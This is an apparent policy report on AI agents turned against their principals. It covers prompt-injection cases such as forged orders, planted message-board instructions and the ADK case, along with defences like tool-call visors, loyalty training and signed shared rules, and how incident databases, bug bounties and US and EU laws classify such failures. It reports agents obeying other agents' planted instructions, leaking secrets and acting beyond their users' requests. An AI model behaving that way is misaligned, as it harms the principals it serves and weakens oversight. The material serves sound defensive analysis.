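OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) splits the subject more visibly, placing prompt injection under "Robustness", beside jailbreaks. On OpenAI's own test of injections in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79%, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan ran a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Allowing repeated attempts makes a large difference, since an attack that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%, chance of working at least once in 15 independent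 tries.

In another test in the "Alignment" chapter, an agent doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board that contained instructions to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them.

The message board seems to fit OpenAI's description of indirect prompt injection, since the instructions came from outside content. OpenAI classes the test under alignment because it is studying whether agents seek out and follow other agents without being asked to by their users. The two sets of figures for Sol are not directly comparable, since OpenAI kept revising the message board to provoke failures. But someone who read only the robustness results would learn that Sol resisted 96% of injections and miss the setting where it obeyed planted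 instructions about half the time.

The message-board test also counts contact with other agents as undesirable in itself, which makes sense for a browsing task. But in the licence sale, the buyer's agent has to talk to the seller's agent, so a low rate of engagement would not be a good result.

Google's advice to developers treats prompt injection as a security problem. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, describe a refund agent and a customer who demands $10,000 for a $149 order. They say that telling the agent never to refund more than the order total is not enough, because such instructions are "soft constraints" that an injection can bypass. They assume an attacker can trick the model, so they put the protection outside it. Each agent signs its changes to the database with its own key, its code runs in an isolated environment, and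 a gateway applies fixed rules to what goes in and out. The signature shows which agent made a change, but a tricked agent would sign a bad refund too, so the gateway has to enforce the limit.

### Checking tool calls

AgentVisor, the defence that Ying and colleagues developed, also assumes that the agent might fall for an attack. It separates reading from authority. The agent that reads outside text can only propose a tool call, such as sending an email or placing an order, and a second model, the visor, decides whether to allow it. The visor never sees the outside text. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, a short structured summary of earlier steps and the proposed call, and then makes three checks:

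- Suitability: whether an assistant in this role may use the tool.
- Taint: whether the action serves the user's request or a reasonable step towards it.
- Integrity: whether details such as the recipient or the amount match what the user specified.

In the licence sale, a forged order for the premium product would pass the suitability check, because a purchasing agent may place orders. It should fail the integrity check, because the product and price do not match the buyer's request. The visor would then return an explanation of the problem, and the agent could propose one replacement call, which would run without another check.

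Ying and colleagues tested AgentVisor on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the visor. The most effective of their seven attacks through outside content succeeded 45.1% of the time without a defence and 0.7% with AgentVisor. The agent completed 85% of ordinary tasks either way. The main drawback was that tasks took longer. They averaged 9.1 seconds instead of 6.5 when there was no attack, and 11.3 instead of 6.6 when there was one.

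When Ying and colleagues removed the chance to correct a call, so that the visor could only block calls, the agent completed 13% of its users' tasks during attacks, compared with 67% in the full version.

People wrote all seven types of attack by hand, without using a program that searches for weaknesses. Ying and colleagues did add text aimed at the visor, but that text never worked. However, Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite research in which attackers got around 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. In the original reports, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of those defences. The 0.7% is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

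The visor's isolation also keeps it from detecting some lies, because it never receives what the seller wrote. If the buyer asked for the licence at 60, a purchase at 95 would fail the integrity check. But if the buyer asked for the best price available, up to 100, the same purchase would pass all three checks, even though the seller had lied about its lowest price.

### Training agents to be loyal

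People who see a turned agent as misaligned would rather change the agent. Huang and colleagues do this by training models against two failures. In exploitable information leakage, another party can work out something private from the agent's replies and use it against the principal. In manipulative information uptake, which their manipulation test detects, outside content changes the agent's decision.

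They measure leakage as

*L* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Each secret *i* has a weight *w* from 1 to 3 for how much harm its disclosure could do, and a score *s* from 0 to 1 for how much of it the other party could recover. Suppose the buyer's two secrets are that it would pay up to 100 (weight 3) and that its current licence expires on Friday (weight 2). If a reply reveals the deadline (score 1) and hints at the maximum price (score 0.33), the weighted average is *L* = (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.33)/5, or about 0.60.

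The reward for a reply is *U* − 0.5*L*, where *U* is the reply's progress on the principal's task, from 0 to 1. An agent that says nothing useful leaks nothing but gets a reward of 0. A reply with *U* = 0.67 and the leakage above would get 0.37, so training does not favour silence.

During training, the model writes several replies to the same conversation. A separate language model, which has not seen the secrets, plays the opponent and tries to infer them from each reply. A judge, also a language model, compares the guesses with the actual secrets and scores the reply's usefulness. The training method, GRPO, then makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. For manipulation, the model makes decisions from material that includes planted content, without a live opponent. It earns rewards for choosing correctly and citing authorised evidence.

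| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 54% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 59% | 71% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 52% | 80% |

For comparison, GPT-5.5 leaked 19% and decided correctly 84% of the time without this training, and Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11% and decided correctly 88% of the time. The small models therefore caught up on leakage but not on resisting manipulation, which still led to wrong decisions in a fifth to a third of cases.

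The trained models also made more progress on their principals' tasks. Huang and colleagues found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of replies, with similar rates before and after training, so the models had not learned to protect secrets by lying. The researchers checked Qwen3-4B for side effects and found no decline on three maths tests and one story comprehension test, although they checked only one training run. Training the same model on school maths problems instead worsened its loyalty scores, which supports the view that loyalty is separate from general ability.

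Prompting a model to reason about loyalty before it answers takes fewer resources than training it. The prompt cut Llama's leakage to 19% but left Marin's unchanged. Qwen3-4B made correct decisions 73% of the time with the prompt, compared with 66% after training.

These leakage scores cover single replies, but a real negotiation may contain dozens, and each could give something away. In the leaks that remained after training, the agent typically made a legitimate request and then supported it with a private fact that nobody had asked for.

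### Enforcing rules between agents

A visor and a loyal agent both protect the buyer without limiting the seller. In the simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues built, the rules apply where one agent's action affects another. Every action is a signed entry in a shared record, and an entry that breaks an agreed rule has no effect. When the researchers recorded signed actions but enforced no rules, the town was as unstable as before.

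One organisation could run such a system for everyone, but the others would have to trust it. To test this, the researchers divided ten agents among three organisations. In some runs, one organisation cheated by letting its own agents' crimes through, deleting the evidence and filing false reports against other organisations' agents. The table gives totals for five runs of each arrangement.

| Who enforced the rules | Crimes by the host or cheating organisation's agents | False reports upheld |
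|---|---|---|
| An honest central host | 0 | None filed |
| A cheating central host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organisation, with none cheating | 0 | None filed |
| Every organisation, with one cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

In the shared system, an organisation could not decide whether its own agents' actions were valid, so its cheating could not succeed. The design worked as intended, but this doesn't show that it is secure, because the agents had no means of attacking the protocol itself. The agents' behaviour was less predictable. Under the cheating host, they kept filing complaints that had no effect, and none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation. Companies apparently can't rely on their agents to notice a dishonest platform and respond to it.

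For the licence sale, the two companies could agree that an order is valid only if it refers to an approval signed by the buyer's head office. The seller's agent could still fool the buyer's agent with a forged order, but it could not forge the signature, so the resulting purchase would have no effect.

It is uncertain how much such rules hinder honest agents. The strictest version in the town removed 4 of the agents' 39 tools, all for committing crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure the effect on honest agents, but they cite CaMeL, a different system that limits what an agent can do by design. It solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

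Sharing the record can also harm the buyer, because every party holds a copy of every entry. If the signed approval included the buyer's maximum price of 100, the seller would learn it, which is the leak that loyalty training tries to prevent. A private price limit therefore belongs in the buyer's own checks, not in the shared rules.

### Which defence stops which attack

Each defence also works on cases that belong under another label. AgentVisor treats the agent as untrusted, so it should refuse an order for the premium product whether a seller planted the idea or the agent came up with it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a test in which protections between agents, such as signed messages and cleaned-up text, cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red resembles Huang and colleagues' training against an opponent, but OpenAI reports the results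 as robustness. OpenAI also includes resistance to prompt injection in its alignment training.

A security defence can even make attacks unprofitable, as the conflict view recommends. In the earlier example, a successful message was worth 35 to the seller and each attempt cost 0.35. If AgentVisor held the success rate to 0.69%, as it did against the most effective outside attack, an attempt would earn 0.24 on average, less than it cost.

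However, the three defences stop different things. Nobody has tested them all on the same negotiation, but their designs suggest how each would handle the licence sale.

| What the seller's side does | Checks on tool calls | Loyalty training | Shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants a forged order for the premium product | Stop the purchase, which does not match the request | Makes the agent less likely to obey | Stop the purchase if it needs a signed approval |
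| Lies that 95 is its lowest price | Stop the purchase only if 95 exceeds the buyer's limit | May make the agent less likely to rely on the claim | No effect |
| Asks for the buyer's maximum price | Help only if they also cover messages | Makes the agent less likely to reveal it | No effect on ordinary messages |
| Alters its record of what the companies agreed | No effect | No effect | The buyer's copy exposes the change |

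The forged order is the easiest attack to stop, because it leads to an action that a rule can forbid. Lies and probing questions arrive in messages the seller is allowed to send, so the defence against them depends mostly on the agent's own judgement. Hyland-Wood and colleagues likewise leave such harms to alignment and monitoring. But loyalty training alone would be a weak defence against forged orders, given how often the trained models still made wrong decisions.

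All three defences are therefore useful to a company whose agent trades with outsiders, whatever the company calls the failure. If all the agents are its own, the company needs a shared record less, because an honest central host prevented crime just as well in the simulated town.

However, the company may not be able to adopt all three. It can add checks on tool calls to an agent it already uses if it controls the software that runs them. Training requires access to the model, so customers of a commercial agent depend on the developer to do it. Shared rules require the seller's agreement, and a seller that profits from deception has little reason to agree unless buyers refuse to trade without them.

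## What the label changes in incident records, reporting, bug bounties and liability

When an attack gets past a company's defences, the case may end up in an incident database, a bug bounty claim, a report to a regulator or a lawsuit. Each has its own rules for classifying what happened. Most depend on the harm done and who was affected, and few depend on what the agent was trying to do.

### Several labels for one case

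An incident database can record separately who caused a turned agent's failure, by what route, and whom it harmed, rather than filing the case under one heading. For the forged order in the licence sale, the record might name the seller's agent as the cause, a message disguised as an order from head office as the route, and the buyer as the victim. A security engineer and an alignment researcher could both accept this record and still disagree about what to call the case.

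The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) works in a similar way. *The AI risk repository* (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and found that people used the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem, which made it harder to coordinate a response. The repository therefore classifies every risk twice, by its cause and by its domain.

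The causal taxonomy described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* has three fields: the entity responsible (human or AI), the intent (whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal) and the timing (before or after deployment). Each field has an "other" option for unclear cases.

MIT designed these fields for risks described in documents, and anyone who applies them to a real case must first decide which event to classify. The case in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) repository, in which an outsider's text could lead one agent to trigger a more powerful one, contains at least three events.

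| Event in the ADK case | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainers give the sorting agent a collaborator's account | Human | Unintentional | Before deployment |
| An outsider writes text to mislead the sorting agent | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
| The sorting agent calls the more powerful agent | AI | Unintentional, if it was trying to follow the project's guidelines | After deployment |

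Someone who codes only the outsider's text will record an attack by a human, while someone who codes only the agent's call will record a failure by an AI. Both are right, so people can end up disputing which event counts instead of which label applies. Recording all three events avoids this but takes longer.

The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and several of the subdomains fit an agent that has been turned against its principal. The table applies MIT's definitions to the ADK case and to two versions of the licence sale.

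| MIT subdomain | ADK case | Forged order for the premium product | Lie that raises the price to 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, security vulnerabilities and attacks | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since the lie may exploit no vulnerability |
| 4.2, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Only if the attacker uses AI for it | Yes, if the seller used its agent to deceive | Yes, if the seller used its agent to deceive |
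| 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7.6, multi-agent risks | Yes, because of how the agents were connected | Yes, because of the companies' incentives | Yes, because of the companies' incentives |

The ADK case fits most naturally under subdomain 2.2, whose definition mentions weaknesses in software development toolchains. The multi-agent entry also fits, and better than the conflict label did, because it covers both risks from agents' incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and risks from the structure of a multi-agent system, which can create new security vulnerabilities. The two agents in Google's repository had the same principals and were not in conflict, but the connection between them created the weakness.

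The disagreement between the behavioural and intent definitions of alignment also appears in subdomain 7.1. Its heading refers to an AI pursuing "its own goals", which excludes an agent that was only fooled. Its description refers to AI systems "acting in conflict with human goals or values", especially those of designers or users, which could include every turned agent. Two careful people could therefore code the same purchase differently.

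### The OECD's record of the ADK case

The OECD's monitor also uses several fields. Its entry on the ADK case lists businesses as the affected stakeholders and economic and reputational damage as the harms. It links the case to two of the OECD's AI principles, one on robustness and digital security and one on privacy and data governance. Although the entry's title calls the case an agent-to-agent attack, it has no field for who started the attack or whether one agent reached another.

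The OECD's monitor separates incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it could occur. It classed this case as an incident, and its AI-generated explanation cites the "demonstrated" attack paths and a breach of obligations that protect intellectual property. "Hazard" would have been the better label, because Lisichkin tested the attacks on a replica and reported no real theft or malicious merge. The OECD warns that information in the monitor does not represent its official views.

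The mistake would matter to anyone who uses the monitor to count how often agents have caused damage. An error about whether harm happened distorts that count more than a doubtful choice between "security" and "misalignment".

### Counting cases and finding an owner

Using several labels can also make counts misleading. Suppose a database holds 100 cases of turned agents, and its editors label 80 as security failures, 60 as misalignment and 30 as conflict, for a total of 170 labels. At least 40 cases must carry both of the first two labels (80 + 60 − 100 = 40), and as many as 60 could. A reader who sees only "60 misalignment cases" can't tell how many of them involved an attack on the agent.

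The editors can solve most of this by publishing the number of cases and the overlaps as well as the totals for each label. Changes to the categories are harder to deal with. MIT added multi-agent risks to its scheme later than the other subdomains, and the AI Incident Database, a separate collection of reported failures, still describes an older version with 23 subdomains. Because that version has no multi-agent category, a count under it would show zero multi-agent cases, however many had happened.

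If a case belongs to the security team, the alignment team and the people who run the marketplace, each may wait for the others to make the repair. A single label would show whose job it is, but so would a separate field naming the owner, who can be whoever is able to make the repair soonest. In the ADK case, this was the team that could take away the sorting agent's account, whatever anyone thought of the agent's values.

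An incident record's field for the agent's aim needs an "unknown" option, because a log may show who sent a message without showing whether the agent misidentified the sender or adopted a new goal. Without that option, editors will have to guess, and later readers may treat those guesses as data.

### Why Google did not pay for the first ADK finding

Lisichkin submitted both findings to Google's reward programme for open-source software, which pays outsiders to report flaws privately. Google accepted the first report, fixed the weakness and credited him on its page of honourable mentions, but the panel paid nothing. Lisichkin published the panel's explanation: "We don't reward vulnerability reports that require social engineering" to compromise the software supply chain. A maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change.

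The panel did not dispute that the flaw was a security matter, so a different label would not have helped Lisichkin. His reward depended on how far the attack could go without a person's help. The panel treated planting text that misled the sorting agent as exploiting a flaw, but treated misleading the maintainer as social engineering, even though the attacker used false text both times.

The decision was stricter than the programme's written rules seem to require. In September 2025, Google's rules invited reports of badly configured GitHub Actions, the automation that ran these agents. Rewards for supply-chain compromises ranged from $1,337 to $13,337 in standard projects and up to $31,337 in flagship ones. The panel could pay less for a flaw that needed "unusual user interaction", but merging a pull request is ordinary work for a maintainer, and Google did not list social engineering among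 the things that generally earned nothing. But the panel had discretion over every payment, and Google told Lisichkin that other internal processes would have stopped the attack unless the attacker fooled somebody.

The second finding is a better test of this reasoning, because the attacker could have stolen credentials without misleading a maintainer. Google had removed the affected workflows by 2 July 2026. On 16 July, it judged the impact smaller than it seemed, because its staff would have reviewed any code before importing it. Lisichkin was still waiting for the panel to decide on a reward when he published his account on 3 August.

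Google has since restricted the same programme. On 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities because of a flood of automated submissions, most of them invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The pause does not apply to supply-chain reports or to reports already submitted (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*), so a new report like Lisichkin's should still be eligible. Google has promised an update on the programme in the first quarter of 2027.

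### What the AI bounties cover

Google has a separate programme for its AI products, announced in October 2025, which excludes most of what turns an agent but covers some of the effects. Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The programme does cover "rogue actions" and the theft of sensitive data. *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, explains that these are covered when an indirect prompt injection causes them.

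Google therefore bases its bounties on what an injection does to a victim. Its earlier criteria (Google, 2023) similarly covered injections that victims could not see and that changed their accounts or assets, but excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session. Under the current programme, an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product can earn $20,000 before any bonus, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

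The word "rogue" illustrates the confusion that MIT's researchers complained about. OWASP's "rogue agents" include misaligned agents that nobody attacked, whereas Google uses "rogue actions" for the effects of attacks and excludes alignment issues.

Google directs content problems away from its bug bounty more because of how they are fixed than because of how serious they are. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) say that users should report these problems through each product's feedback tool, because it records details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need those details to diagnose the model's behaviour and retrain it. A bounty report works better for a flaw that engineers can fix in one place.

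OpenAI handles the central case of a turned agent under safety, whereas Google handles it in a programme for security flaws and abuse. In March 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty to its existing security programme, to cover risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities. The new programme's first category is third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text gets a victim's agent to take a harmful action or leak sensitive information (OpenAI, 2026).

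| Finding | Google's AI programme | OpenAI's safety programme |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text gets an agent to change a user's account or leak data | In scope | In scope, if it works at least half the time |
| An agent takes a harmful action that nobody prompted | Out of scope as an alignment issue | In scope, if the harm is plausible and material |
| A user jailbreaks a model in their own session | Out of scope | Out of scope |
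| A seller's plausible lie gets an agent to overpay | Unclear | Unclear |

The misalignment label makes a real difference in the second row. A researcher who finds that a shopping agent orders expensive products by itself might earn a reward from OpenAI, while Google would refer the problem to product feedback. In the first row, the choice of company affects the name of the programme more than the chance of being paid. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, depending on scope and who owns the problem, so a researcher who picks the wrong programme may still get the reward.

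OpenAI's requirement that an attack work at least half the time is easy to check and keeps out flukes, but it also excludes attacks that are dangerous when someone can repeat them. If each message from a seller's agent works 20% of the time, the agent has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

Neither company's published scope mentions conflict between agents. A researcher who found that two agents waste their principals' money whenever they negotiate would have to report this as harm to a user, and might struggle to say which agent had the bug.

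### California's and New York's reporting laws

Bounties are voluntary, but some laws require developers to report certain failures. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

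| Kind of incident under SB 53 | Could a turned agent qualify? |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" model weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | Not by a message alone, which changes what the model reads and leaves its weights as they were |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | Only in a disaster |
| "Loss of control" of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Possibly, if somebody is hurt |
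| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if the agent deceives the developer, and deceiving its user is not enough |

The licence sale does not meet the test in any row. "Unauthorized access" here refers only to a model's weights, although the phrase sounds like the security view. The law does not define "loss of control", which might seem to describe a buyer whose agent takes orders from a seller, but it counts only if someone dies or suffers a bodily injury.

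A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Suppose a forged order costs each buyer $20,000. Even if wasted money counts as lost property, one incident would have to affect more than 50,000 buyers to pass the $1 billion threshold.

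At that scale, the law might apply more clearly to the attacking agent than to the agents it turned. The listed crimes include "theft by false pretense", which could describe a seller's agent that lies to get money. The buyers' agents have stolen nothing, and an agent that mistakes a forged order for one from its principal has probably not "evaded" anyone's control. This is one of the few places where it could matter legally whether a turned agent was fooled or changed sides, though no court has had to decide it.

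The duty to report falls on the model's developer, so a company whose purchasing agent overspends doesn't have to tell the state, although any member of the public may submit a report through the same system. The ADK findings would not have qualified as a reportable incident, since nobody was hurt and Lisichkin reported no large loss.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to covering turned agents. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, its possible safety incidents included autonomous behaviour by a model "other than at the request of a user" and the "unauthorized use" of a model. The first phrase fits the misalignment view and the second fits the security view, so a forged order for the premium product might have qualified under either. Someone defending the developer could have argued that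 an agent obeying a forged order is not acting autonomously. Under either phrase, the incident also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and one bad purchase would hardly do that.

Lawmakers removed those phrases in early 2026, when they replaced much of the Act with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment, published on the New York State Senate's website, repeats California's language on theft by false pretense and on evading the control of a developer or user. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same provision on models that deceive their developers and the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza,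 Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Ordinary cases of turned agents will therefore be missing from both states' official records. California's records will also be hard to study, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but it will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

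### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of harm. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" can cover harm in which an attacker played a part, so a provider could not avoid reporting simply by calling the case a hack.

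The Act's reporting duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating employees but not buying software licences. In Microsoft's example, an employee planted praise in the sources of an agent that helps with performance reviews. If planted text instead led such an agent to discriminate against a group of workers, the provider might have to report it.

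Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. The code lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The last concerns the manipulation of people, so it would not normally cover a seller's agent misleading a buyer's agent.

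The code lists conflict with other AI systems in an appendix on the sources of systemic risk, not among the four. The appendix describes it as a propensity that a model may have, along with collusion and misalignment with human intent. Hammond and colleagues similarly treat vulnerabilities as something that can contribute to a failure. A developer that follows the code should consider whether its model tends toward conflict with other agents, but a conflict between two agents is a reportable incident only if serious harm follows.

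### Who pays under the EU's product liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof that they were careless, and it expressly treats software as a product. Parts of it seem written with turned agents in mind, but it would not help the buyer in the licence sale.

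The Directive compensates only natural persons, so it excludes the buyer, which is a company. It also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover property or data used only for professional purposes, or purely financial losses.

| What the turned agent does | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
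|---|---|
| Buys a company the premium product at 120 | No, because the victim is a company and lost only money |
| Pays too much for a consumer's holiday | No, because the consumer lost only money |
| Deletes a company's customer records | No, because the data was for professional use |
| Deletes a consumer's family photographs | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused it |

The buyer would have to rely on its contract with the seller and on national law about fraud or misrepresentation. It might also have a claim against the developer of its own agent, but developers often limit their liability in contracts with businesses. The Directive does not let them limit their liability to injured consumers.

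Suppose a shop's agent, while negotiating with a consumer's agent, plants an instruction that leads the consumer's agent to delete the photographs. The consumer's agent is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider cybersecurity requirements that are relevant to safety, and the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the agent. A court could reasonably treat another company's agent as such a product, although the Directive does not mention agents.

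The developer of the consumer's agent could not reduce its liability by blaming the shop. Under the Directive, liability "is not reduced or disallowed" when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, and the recitals give the exploitation of a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example. The developer may still try to recover the money from the shop under national law. If the consumer was also at fault, for example by neglecting to install a security update, a court may reduce the compensation.

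The shop is not liable as a manufacturer merely for using an agent, but if it ordered the attack, the consumer could sue it under ordinary national law. The developer of the shop's agent may be liable under the Directive if that agent was itself defective, for example because it attacked other agents without instructions to do so. The consumer could make this claim without having bought the agent. If both agents were defective and caused the same damage, the consumer could claim the full amount from either developer.

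The Directive leaves open how much resistance to manipulation people are entitled to expect. A developer might argue that no agent resists every injection, so one failure does not prove a defect. A consumer who lost files could answer that the developer knew this and still let the agent delete them without asking. The consumer's argument seems stronger, since a check outside the model could have stopped the deletion, but no court has yet applied the Directive to an agent turned against its principal.

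The developer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence looks weak for ordinary prompt injection, which researchers have documented for years. It might work better for a new kind of manipulation that uses only true statements and exploits a quirk of one model.

Neither "security failure" nor "misalignment" appears in the Directive's test for a defect, and a developer gains nothing by choosing one label over the other. Treating the incident as a security failure may still help the consumer prove a defect. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, and the EU has binding cybersecurity rules for products. The consumer who lost the photographs could cite such a rule if it applied to the agent,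 but would find it much harder to cite one that requires an agent to be loyal.
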